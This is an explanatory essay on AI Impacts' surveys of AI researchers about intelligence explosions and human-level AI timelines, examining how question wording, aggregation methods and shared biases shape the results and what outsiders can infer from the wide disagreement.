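# What the wide disagreement in AI researcher surveys tells outsiders about AI takeoff

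## What did the surveys ask about an intelligence explosion, and how far apart were the answers?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends the Expert Survey on Progress in AI to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The group ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions are about when machines will be able to do various things, and whether the results will be good or bad for people. A small set is about whether progress will continue at something like its old pace or become enormously faster once machines can do everything that people can.

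Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast that would be. Those who expect a fast takeoff often think it would happen through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, the research yields better AI, and progress becomes many times faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one.

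Some version of the loop already runs, since AI companies report that using their own systems speeds up their research (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Tadepalli reserves the word "explosion" for a stronger loop that would keep accelerating AI progress even if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. It will be hard to measure how near that is, because researchers have no common measure of how automated AI research is and no clear idea of what data they would need.

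Outsiders who cannot judge the technical arguments have an obvious reason to ask the people who build the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, argues that researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop, though they are experts in AI and not in forecasting. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions are bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone admits it. When there is no trustworthy model, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding.

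### Who took part

The first two surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 (17%) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and offered each of them $50. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people (15%). Low response rates are ordinary for this type of survey, and Grace and colleagues cite an analysis under which one with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. The larger pool does not seem to have changed the results much, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

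The 2023 answers appear to be the latest available, because Grace's FAQ still described the 2024 survey's results as "coming soon" in June 2026. The 2023 answers are old for this field, since respondents gave them in October of that year, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

AI Impacts puts most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that its survey can cover many topics in about 15 minutes. In 2023, only 879 of the 2,778 respondents answered any question about an intelligence explosion, and each saw one of three versions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so some readers are wrong to suppose from such small numbers that most people skipped the question. Random assignment also makes the groups comparable, so any difference between the answers to two versions comes from the wording or from chance.

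It is harder to establish whether the 15% who responded resemble the 85% who did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this type may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Critics of AI Impacts have tended to suspect instead that people worried about AI were more eager to reply. AI Impacts tried to limit both effects by keeping the invitation vague (the topic was "the future of AI progress") and sending several reminders. It then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

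Some of these gaps affect the answers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates. Most of the other traits showed no significant link with opinion, and few respondents reported a strong prior interest in the subject. But the comparisons that Grace and colleagues describe concern the arrival of human-level AI and its overall effects, not the explosion questions, so readers can only look for bias there indirectly, in the spread of the answers. Those answers don't cluster at one end, as they would if the survey had drawn in mostly enthusiasts or mostly sceptics, and they aren't sparse in the middle, as they would be if it had drawn in both camps.

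### The three questions

Two of the three versions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' term for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, not what has been adopted, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A related term, full automation of labor (FAOL), applies the same test to occupations instead of tasks. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two sound almost equivalent.

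The first version presents an argument that "some people" have made, without mentioning HLMI. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" by choosing one of five bands. The 2023 figures below come from AI Impacts' results page for that round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the earlier figures come from the equivalent page for 2022.

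| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The median answer in all three years was "about even chance", but that is a poor description of what researchers think, because three quarters of the 2023 respondents chose some other band. If all 299 had picked a band at random, each band would have held about 20%. Four of the five came close to that, while the top band held only 9%. The table therefore suggests that few researchers were close to certain that the argument is right, and that no view dominated among the rest.

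The spread of answers across researchers is different from the uncertainty one researcher expresses by answering "about even". If everyone had been unsure, the answers would have fallen in the middle band. Instead, almost a quarter of respondents gave the argument at most a 20% chance of being right, while 29% gave it more than 60%.

The answers changed little over seven years, even though AI changed dramatically. The share of people choosing "about even" or higher went from 51% to 54% to 53%. The shares for individual options moved more, but with 299 answers, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the rise and fall of "likely" may not reflect a real change in opinion.

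In the second version, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and estimated the probability that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. They gave one probability for the two years after HLMI and another for the thirty years after it. The medians among 298 respondents in 2023 were 20% and 80%, the same as in 2022 and 2016.

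The third version uses the same two time spans but asks about ability instead of pace, specifically how likely it is that machine intelligence will be "vastly better than humans at all professions." The median answers from 282 people were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. Both medians were the same in 2022, and the thirty-year median was 50% in 2016. Grace and colleagues conclude from the three questions together that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence. The two-year figures are the relevant ones for a fast takeoff in the strict sense, and they are low but not negligible. The thirty-year figures are equally consistent with a slow takeoff. Because all of these figures are medians, they don't show how widely the answers varied.

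### What the answers do not measure

In the first question, respondents judged an argument that a feedback loop *could* cause a tenfold speed-up, though people often read their answers as forecasts. A respondent could call the argument "quite likely" correct while thinking such a speed-up improbable, or call it "unlikely" while expecting an explosion over eight years instead of five. The argument also assumes that AI does nearly all research, and a respondent who doubts that this will ever happen might still accept the inference or might rate the whole argument lower. The answers give no way to tell these respondents apart.

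A chart caption in the journal paper's own appendix gets this wrong. It describes the responses as estimates that progress will become more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI, when respondents were giving their opinion of an argument. The chart also reverses the percentage bands, putting "quite likely" beside 0–20% and "quite unlikely" beside 81–100%. The table above shows the bands correctly, as they appeared in the question AI Impacts asked, and anyone quoting the result should work from that question.

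The three versions also measure different things. The first covers a period of under five years, starting when nearly all research is automated. The second and third cover two years and thirty years, both starting from HLMI. These starting points could be far apart, because AI could take over research well before it could do every other job. The first two versions concern the pace of technology in general, which laboratories, factories and regulators could hold back even if AI itself improved rapidly. The third concerns AI alone, but its detailed wording counts a machine as "vastly better" if it is vastly cheaper, so a steep fall in price would be enough for a yes.

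The group medians form a plausible sequence. The median probability of a tenfold speed-up is 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, and the median for the argument that one would happen within five years falls in between. Nobody answered more than one version, so these medians do not show that individual researchers hold consistent views. Those who accepted the argument might not have given a high probability to a speed-up within two years, and the same person might have given contradictory answers to different versions.

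### When human-level AI would arrive

Respondents also disagreed about when takeoff could begin. AI Impacts asked half of them fixed-probabilities questions, of the form "in how many years will HLMI be 50% likely?", and the other half fixed-years questions, of the form "how likely is HLMI within 20 years?". In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reported the range covering the middle 70% of the raw 2023 answers.

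| Question about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

In the second row, the dates respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI range from 2030 to 2073, counting from 2023, even with the most extreme 30% of answers left out. Comparing the first and third rows shows the disagreement more clearly. At least 15% of respondents thought HLMI would be 90% likely within 15 years, while at least another 15% thought it would take 20 years or more to become even 10% likely. AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the survey that individuals "disagreed a lot".

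A reader who looks only at the survey's best-known chart could easily miss this. The chart shows the aggregate forecast, a curve made by averaging every respondent's probabilities for each year, which reaches 50% in 2047. The narrow band around it, labeled "95% confidence interval", shows how much the average might have moved if AI Impacts had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population. The band's width depends on how many people answered as well as how much they differ, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. If researchers' probabilities for some year had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% interval around their average would be about 2.7 points either way with the 461 usable HLMI answers of 2022. With the 1,714 answers of 2023, it would be about 1.4 points,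 even though the researchers would disagree just as much in both years.

This happened in the published chart, where the band for 2023 is thinner than the one for 2022. Grace and colleagues say in the caption that the larger sample is the reason and that respondents' predictions did not converge. Adamczewski calculated that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire plot.

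## How much do the answers depend on the wording and on the way they are combined?

The aggregate forecast of 2047 for HLMI combines answers to fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for years, and fixed-years questions, which ask for probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years using the fixed-probabilities answers alone, and after 34 years using the fixed-years answers alone.

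Both formats ask about the same event. Someone who answers "20 years" when asked how soon HLMI will be 50% likely should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first survey, calls the formats logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on a person's probability curve. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so different beliefs in the two groups can't plausibly explain a factor of two.

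The effect has appeared every time researchers have looked for it. In 2016 the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years when asked for a date, but a 30% chance within 40 years when asked for a probability, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Grace (2022) reported preliminary figures of 29 and 46 years for the two formats in the 2022 survey. In a separate team's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, which used a slightly easier definition of human-level AI, the fixed-probabilities format shortened timelines by 57% (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*). AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same pattern among non-experts, who were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

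Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts averages the two. The resulting date, 2047, falls between the two groups' dates, and neither group's answers support it.

The effect matters less for comparisons over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shortened by 12 years in both formats, which is good evidence that opinion changed.

### Tasks or occupations

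An even larger gap separates HLMI, which covers all tasks, from FAOL, which covers all occupations. The aggregate forecasts in all three surveys put FAOL much later than HLMI. It should come no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
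| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

The raw answers differ just as sharply. In 2016 the median estimate of the chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. In 2023 the medians were 30% and 2%.

In the 2016 survey, respondents in the fixed-probabilities format gave a median of 40 years to an even chance of HLMI, but 50 years to an even chance that machines could do the job of an AI researcher. These medians imply that machines will be able to do every task a decade before they can do AI research, which is itself a collection of tasks. An intelligence explosion would begin with the automation of AI research, so the surveys give no coherent date for its start.

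Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they mention several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or another disaster could reasonably have given later dates for FAOL. But to account for the whole gap, the disaster would have to set the forecast back by about 70 years, and many respondents would have to have noticed the missing instruction, so this probably explains only a small part of it.

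The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. A respondent who has just thought of a very hard job to automate will naturally give a late date for automating all jobs. The 2016 medians fit this explanation, since they put an even chance of automating the hard job 100 years away and every job 90 years away. If so, thinking about specific jobs might have made the FAOL answers more carefully considered, or it might have made them too late.

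The two questions may also mean different things to respondents. Some may think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of an occupation as including physical work and open-ended responsibility. The gap would then reflect different forecasts for two different events, not a framing effect. AI Impacts could test some of this by asking about FAOL without the preceding questions about jobs, or by putting the missing instruction before it.

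Most readers hear only about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies only three points, each a year and a probability. One group gave probabilities for fixed years and the other gave years for fixed probabilities, so AI Impacts can't average the points directly across the two groups. Instead, it turns each person's three points into a curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone will be feasible within t years.

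The curves come from the gamma distribution, a family with two adjustable numbers called shape and scale. If a respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, AI Impacts chooses the shape and scale that minimize

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

Averaging these fitted curves gives the aggregate forecast.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, so the fitting changes some people's answers. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. Bad fits like this affect roughly one respondent in seven. But when Adamczewski refitted the answers with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate forecast barely moved.

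The far end of the curve is less reliable. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, but Zhang and colleagues point out that some respondents may think human-level AI will never arrive. For about half the sample, the FAOL date of 2116 also depends on extending the fitted curve, because respondents in the fixed-years format gave no probability for any year after 2073.

### Means, medians and odds

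Taking the mean of the probabilities is one way to combine forecasts. Averaging the years instead would not work here, because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. In the raw 2023 answers, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and for two forecasts the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their odds. Adamczewski compares it with the ordinary mean in two cases:

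- **Forecasts of 1% and 10%.** The ordinary mean is 5.5%. The odds are 1/99 and 1/9, the square root of their product is about 0.034, and converting back to a probability gives 3.2%.
- **Forecasts of 0.1% and 10%.** The ordinary mean is 5.05%, almost the same as before. The odds are now 1/999 and 1/9, and the geometric mean gives 1.0%.

The lower forecaster became ten times more sceptical, but the ordinary mean hardly changed. This favours the geometric mean if people who give extreme probabilities have good reasons for them, and counts against it if they are overconfident.

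The geometric mean of odds doesn't work on this survey's answers. Many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and many more have fitted curves that are indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in any given year. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero however many people disagree, a single 100% makes it infinite, and the two together leave it undefined. An analyst could replace the extreme answers with milder ones, such as 1% and 99%, but the result would depend heavily on the cut-offs. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean with cut-offs near 10% and 90%. Those cut-offs are severe, because half the respondents had to name dates for exactly those two probabilities.

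Adamczewski chose the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that they are two wordings of one question. The table compares this with the published method. The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's own summary and differs slightly from the published 2116.

| Answers combined | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
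| FAOL only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The headline date moves from 2047 to 2073 when the same answers are analysed differently. Adamczewski does not present 2073 as a correction, and reports only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is. The median is mostly a convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

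The date of 2843 comes from taking the mean of answers that disagree strongly. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL curves form one big cluster near 0 and another near 1. Their mean is a middling probability that few respondents hold, and it stays below 80% for centuries because the sceptics' low probabilities reduce it. The median moves from the lower cluster to the upper one once more than half the curves are there, so it makes the group look more certain than it is. The HLMI answers are less polarized, so the choice between mean and median matters less for them.

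In the pooled data, the middle half of experts' probabilities for full automation by 2048 runs from 1% to 60%. Some of that range comes from mixing wordings, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. But wording can't account for all of the range, because respondents who answered the HLMI question in a single format still gave dates decades apart, as the raw answers in the previous section show.

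The way the answers are combined usually affects the 50% date less than the wording does. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the respondents' shape and scale parameters, which they expected to be more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. Applying this method to the 2016 answers moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058, a difference of three years, compared with 17 years for the format of the question.

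### Errors that respondents share

Averaging many forecasts can cancel out individuals' independent mistakes, but a framing effect pushes everyone who sees the same wording in the same direction. If a format makes answers ten years too late on average, surveying ten thousand people won't correct that. The gap between formats was 17 years in the 2022 survey and the same in 2023, when nearly four times as many people answered.

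Because the two groups' 50% dates are 17 years apart, at least one must be 8.5 years or more from the date that the evidence available in 2023 best supported. Averaging the formats removes the error only if they are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that large framing effects suggest "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide".

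Some answers hold up much better. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways:

| Question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
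| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

One of these medians looks incoherent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The same thing happened in 2022, and Grace suggested then that it might be an accident of sampling, since different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The last column supports this. The median is 5% when just under half of respondents give 10% or more, and 10% when just over half do.

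This is evidence that wording doesn't always matter much. The first question even had a somewhat different format, in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. But all four questions asked for probabilities as percentages, and none gave respondents anything to compare a small risk with.

In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues surveyed college graduates who were not AI experts. They gave participants examples of low-probability events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1 in 30 million, nearly six orders of magnitude below what people had said without the examples. Because the researchers added the examples and changed the answer format at the same time, it isn't clear which caused the difference.

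Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is probably not a big problem for the surveys of researchers. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they all really believed the probability was tiny. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the effect had been observed only once, and that the answers people give after seeing the examples may be no more reliable than those they give without them. People who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably come across other small risks, yet they give similar or slightly higher numbers.

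The reply is convincing against the idea that researchers are rounding up tiny numbers, but less so against the possibility that they have no settled probability in mind and would give a different one if asked differently. The point about people who have thought a lot about AI is also weak. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worry about AI may have led those people to think about it. Giving AI researchers the same examples and the "1 in X" format would directly test whether their answers depend on the wording.

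### What this means for the explosion questions

AI Impacts used the two formats only for questions about narrow tasks, occupations and HLMI, and has never asked an intelligence-explosion question in matched wordings. Its three explosion questions are about different things, so a difference between their answers can't show a framing effect. Readers have to guess from the rest of the survey how much the wording affects those answers.

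Two of the explosion questions fix the period, at two and thirty years after HLMI, and ask for a probability. In the timing questions, that format produces later dates. If the effect carries over, asking how many years after HLMI a tenfold speed-up would become 50% likely would have made respondents seem to expect a faster takeoff. This is a guess, though, because AI Impacts has not compared the formats for periods shorter than ten years, and people may think about a two-year period quite differently.

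The choice between mean and median also matters. In 2016 the median chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 50%. Answers skewed this way usually have a mean above their median, so reporting means would probably have made a fast takeoff look more likely.

The medians for a speed-up were stable across the surveys, but that doesn't rule out an error caused by the wording. AI Impacts asked the question in the same words each time, so any such error would have repeated.

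## What can an outsider infer from the disagreement itself?

Katja Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that researchers' predictions on many of the survey's questions vary so widely that "they must each be fairly inaccurate on average". She adds that this doesn't indicate whether the group's combined judgment is good. Simple algebra shows why she is right about both.

Let x be one respondent's probability that some claim is true, and let m be the average of everyone's probabilities. Let T be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The respondent's squared error is (x − T)², which runs from 0 (certain and right) to 1 (certain and wrong). Since x − T equals (x − m) + (m − T),

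(x − T)² = (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T).

Averaging over all the respondents removes the last term, because differences from an average always cancel out. What remains is

average individual squared error = squared error of the average + variance of the answers.

If researchers' answers vary widely, their errors must be large on average, whatever the truth turns out to be. The average of their answers could still be close to the truth or far from it.

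In 2023, for example, respondents chose bands when answering the question about the explosion argument. If we assume that everyone in a band meant its midpoint (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), the mean is 43.6% and the variance is 0.065.

| Squared error | If the argument is correct | If the argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answer (43.6%) | 0.318 | 0.190 |
| Average respondent | 0.383 | 0.255 |
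| Someone who always says 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The average respondent does worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50%, whether or not the argument is correct. The pooled answer always does better than the average respondent, but it beats a 50% guess only if the argument is wrong.

The comparison in the last column is very close. If every answer were one percentage point below its midpoint, the average respondent would score 0.246 and narrowly win. There is also no clean test of whether the argument is "broadly correct", since people would disagree about whether a sevenfold speed-up over six years was enough. A large squared error isn't proof of bad reasoning either. A forecaster who gives 30% to many events, of which exactly 30% happen, is perfectly calibrated but still has an average squared error of 0.21.

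The identity also holds for groups that know nothing. Suppose 299 people picked bands at random and ended up spread evenly over all five. Their average would be 50% and their variance 0.08, so the pooled answer would score 0.25, while individuals would score 0.33 on average. Pooling would help these guessers more than it helps the researchers because the guessers disagree more. An outsider therefore needs another reason to trust the pooled answer.

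### The case for moving towards the average

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem, how people should respond when they learn that someone equally competent disagrees with them. Adam Elga and David Christensen have defended the equal-weight view, which holds that people should give the other person's opinion as much weight as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) recounts Christensen's best-known example. Friends are splitting a restaurant bill, and Christensen works out in his head that each share is $43. A friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. He may discount his friend's answer if she has had more to drink, but not merely because it differs from his.

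An outsider has even more reason to give way than Christensen does, because AI researchers know more about AI than most outsiders do.

Averaging also helps statistically, because independent errors tend to cancel. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the example of Metaculus, a forecasting website where Hickman works. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, commentators contradicted one another, and one outlet ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" two weeks beforehand. The combined forecast on Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. But those forecasters could follow the news and revise their numbers, whereas AI Impacts'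 respondents each answered once, about something much further from anyone's experience.

Grace's own defence is that policy rests on guesses anyway. But she says the forecasts are probably not reliable, and that more dedicated analysis of the issues is often better than acting on the exact numbers.

She also points to a use for the survey that doesn't require accurate numbers. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey showed this was false. The answers about an intelligence explosion likewise show that researchers neither all regard the idea as fantasy nor all accept it.

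### The case for discounting it

Besides framing effects, respondents might share errors that come from a common education and reading list. Even a small correlation between their errors makes averaging much less useful. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, then n respondents count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 299 researchers who judged the explosion argument would count as about ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, and nobody can measure it directly until there is an outcome to compare the answers with.

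Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, raise this objection against AI Impacts' survey by name. They see no clear reason why pooling forecasts should improve accuracy when most of the forecasters might share the same biases. They suspect, for example, that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. That bias could push the answers about an intelligence explosion upwards without changing how spread out they are.

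In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly uses shared error to argue against the equal-weight view. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They meet and average their estimates to get 80%. The equal-weight view implies that 80% is now the reasonable opinion for them to hold, although all they have done is compare two mistakes. Kelly also considers a case in which one person correctly gives a claim 20% and another, with the same evidence, wrongly gives it 80%. He finds it implausible that both should move equally far. In earlier work he defended a steadfast view, on which people can reasonably keep their opinion after learning that a peer disagrees.

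Kelly's argument is of limited help to outsiders because it applies to people who have examined the evidence and judged it well. He grants that a third party who knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another says 80% can do no better than 50%. Most people who read about the survey are roughly in that position. Someone who has worked through the arguments about takeoff is not, but still has to decide whether they have read the evidence correctly, and researchers at both ends of the scale presumably think that they have.

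Could an outsider pick out the researchers who are most likely to be right? The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/expert problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five sources of evidence that he thought a novice could use. The survey offers little of any of them:

- **The experts' arguments.** The published percentages come without any.
- **Agreement from other experts.** This is exactly what is missing.
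- **Credentials.** Everyone qualified for the survey in the same way, by publishing at a leading venue.
- **Interests and biases.** The answers are anonymous, and researchers could have motives for exaggerating AI's prospects or for playing them down.
- **Track records.** Researchers have made other forecasts that outsiders can check, but nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions.

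A defender of equal weight can reply that novices who can't rank the experts should count them all equally, as the pooled answer does. That is a good reply only if the respondents are experts on takeoff, and there may be no such experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is of this more radical kind. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a trusted model, which is part of how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. They argue that neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, so any number is a guess. A good record on other subjects wouldn't help. Nobody should believe a claim, made without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even if it comes from someone who has called many elections correctly.

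Their argument is about extinction, and only part of it applies to takeoff. As with extinction, no past event closely resembles machines taking over research, and there is no agreed model of what would follow. They also argue that forecasting scores can't expose people who exaggerate very small risks. They calculate that if a forecaster were perfect except for never going below 1%, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to detect the flaw. But that problem doesn't arise for a claim that researchers give a 44% chance on average. They also think AI milestones are more feasible to forecast than extinction, and an intelligence explosion seems to fall somewhere between the two.

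Hickman replies that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words rather than numbers. They want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and people mean very different things by words like "negligible". Hickman also thinks it is worth estimating the probability of events without close precedents, such as nuclear escalation, partly because doing so makes people ask what would change their minds.

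The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to the public, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. By that standard, a private person could let the pooled answer influence their opinion about takeoff, but a legislator could not use it to justify a ban.

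### Using the pooled answer as an anchor or as evidence

Suppose one onlooker gives the explosion argument a 10% chance of being correct and another gives it 80%. Both then learn that the researchers' pooled answer is about 44%. To decide how much this should influence them, they could treat it as an anchor, meaning a respectable estimate to average with their own. Or they could treat it as evidence, and ask how much more likely researchers would be to give such answers if the argument were correct than if it were wrong.

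| Onlooker's starting probability | After using 44% as an anchor with half the weight | After using it as weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 12% |
| 80% | 62% | 83% |

The middle column is a plain average of 44% and the starting probability. The last column multiplies the onlooker's starting odds by a likelihood ratio of 1.2. That ratio would be right if researchers had, say, a 60% chance of giving answers like these when the argument is correct and a 50% chance when it is wrong. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.2 to 9, which is 12%, and odds of 4 to 1 become 4.8 to 1, which is 83%.

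Treating the survey as an anchor halves the gap between the onlookers, from 70 points to 35. If they treat it as weak evidence instead, the gap stays about the same, and the more confident onlooker's estimate rises instead of falling. So two people can take the survey at face value and still disagree about whether it should make a believer in an intelligence explosion more or less confident.

Using the anchor makes sense for an onlooker who thinks the researchers have already considered everything the onlooker knows, know more besides, and don't mostly err in one direction. It suits someone whose 10% was a first impression. The weight of one half is only an illustration, and someone with no opinion might adopt the 44%.

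An outsider who has studied the arguments, and has reasons that many respondents may not have considered, would do better to treat the answers as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether researchers' opinions are sensitive to the facts that would cause an explosion. If the opinions come mostly from temperament, or from a general attitude toward speculative arguments, researchers would answer much the same whether or not the argument was correct, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, which is some reason to suspect this. But perhaps researchers could learn little from the progress of those years about what would happen once AI did nearly all the research, in which case they were right not to change their answers. A good record on related forecasts would justify a larger ratio.

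It would also help to know what the respondents meant by their numbers. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes up likelihood and ignorance. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The actual chance could be as low as 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars.

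A researcher who rates the explosion argument "about even" could likewise have weighed strong evidence on both sides, or have almost no evidence at all. The difference matters when combining answers. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined confidence rises to 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule lowers it to about 4%. He recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. AI Impacts asked neither question about the explosion.

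### Whether debate would bring researchers together

Respondents filled in the survey without hearing each other's reasons, and many may not have realised how much their colleagues disagreed. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although the dates respondents gave were often decades apart.

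So the spread doesn't show that informed experts still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. Some of it might disappear after an hour's conversation if people had read "broadly correct" differently.

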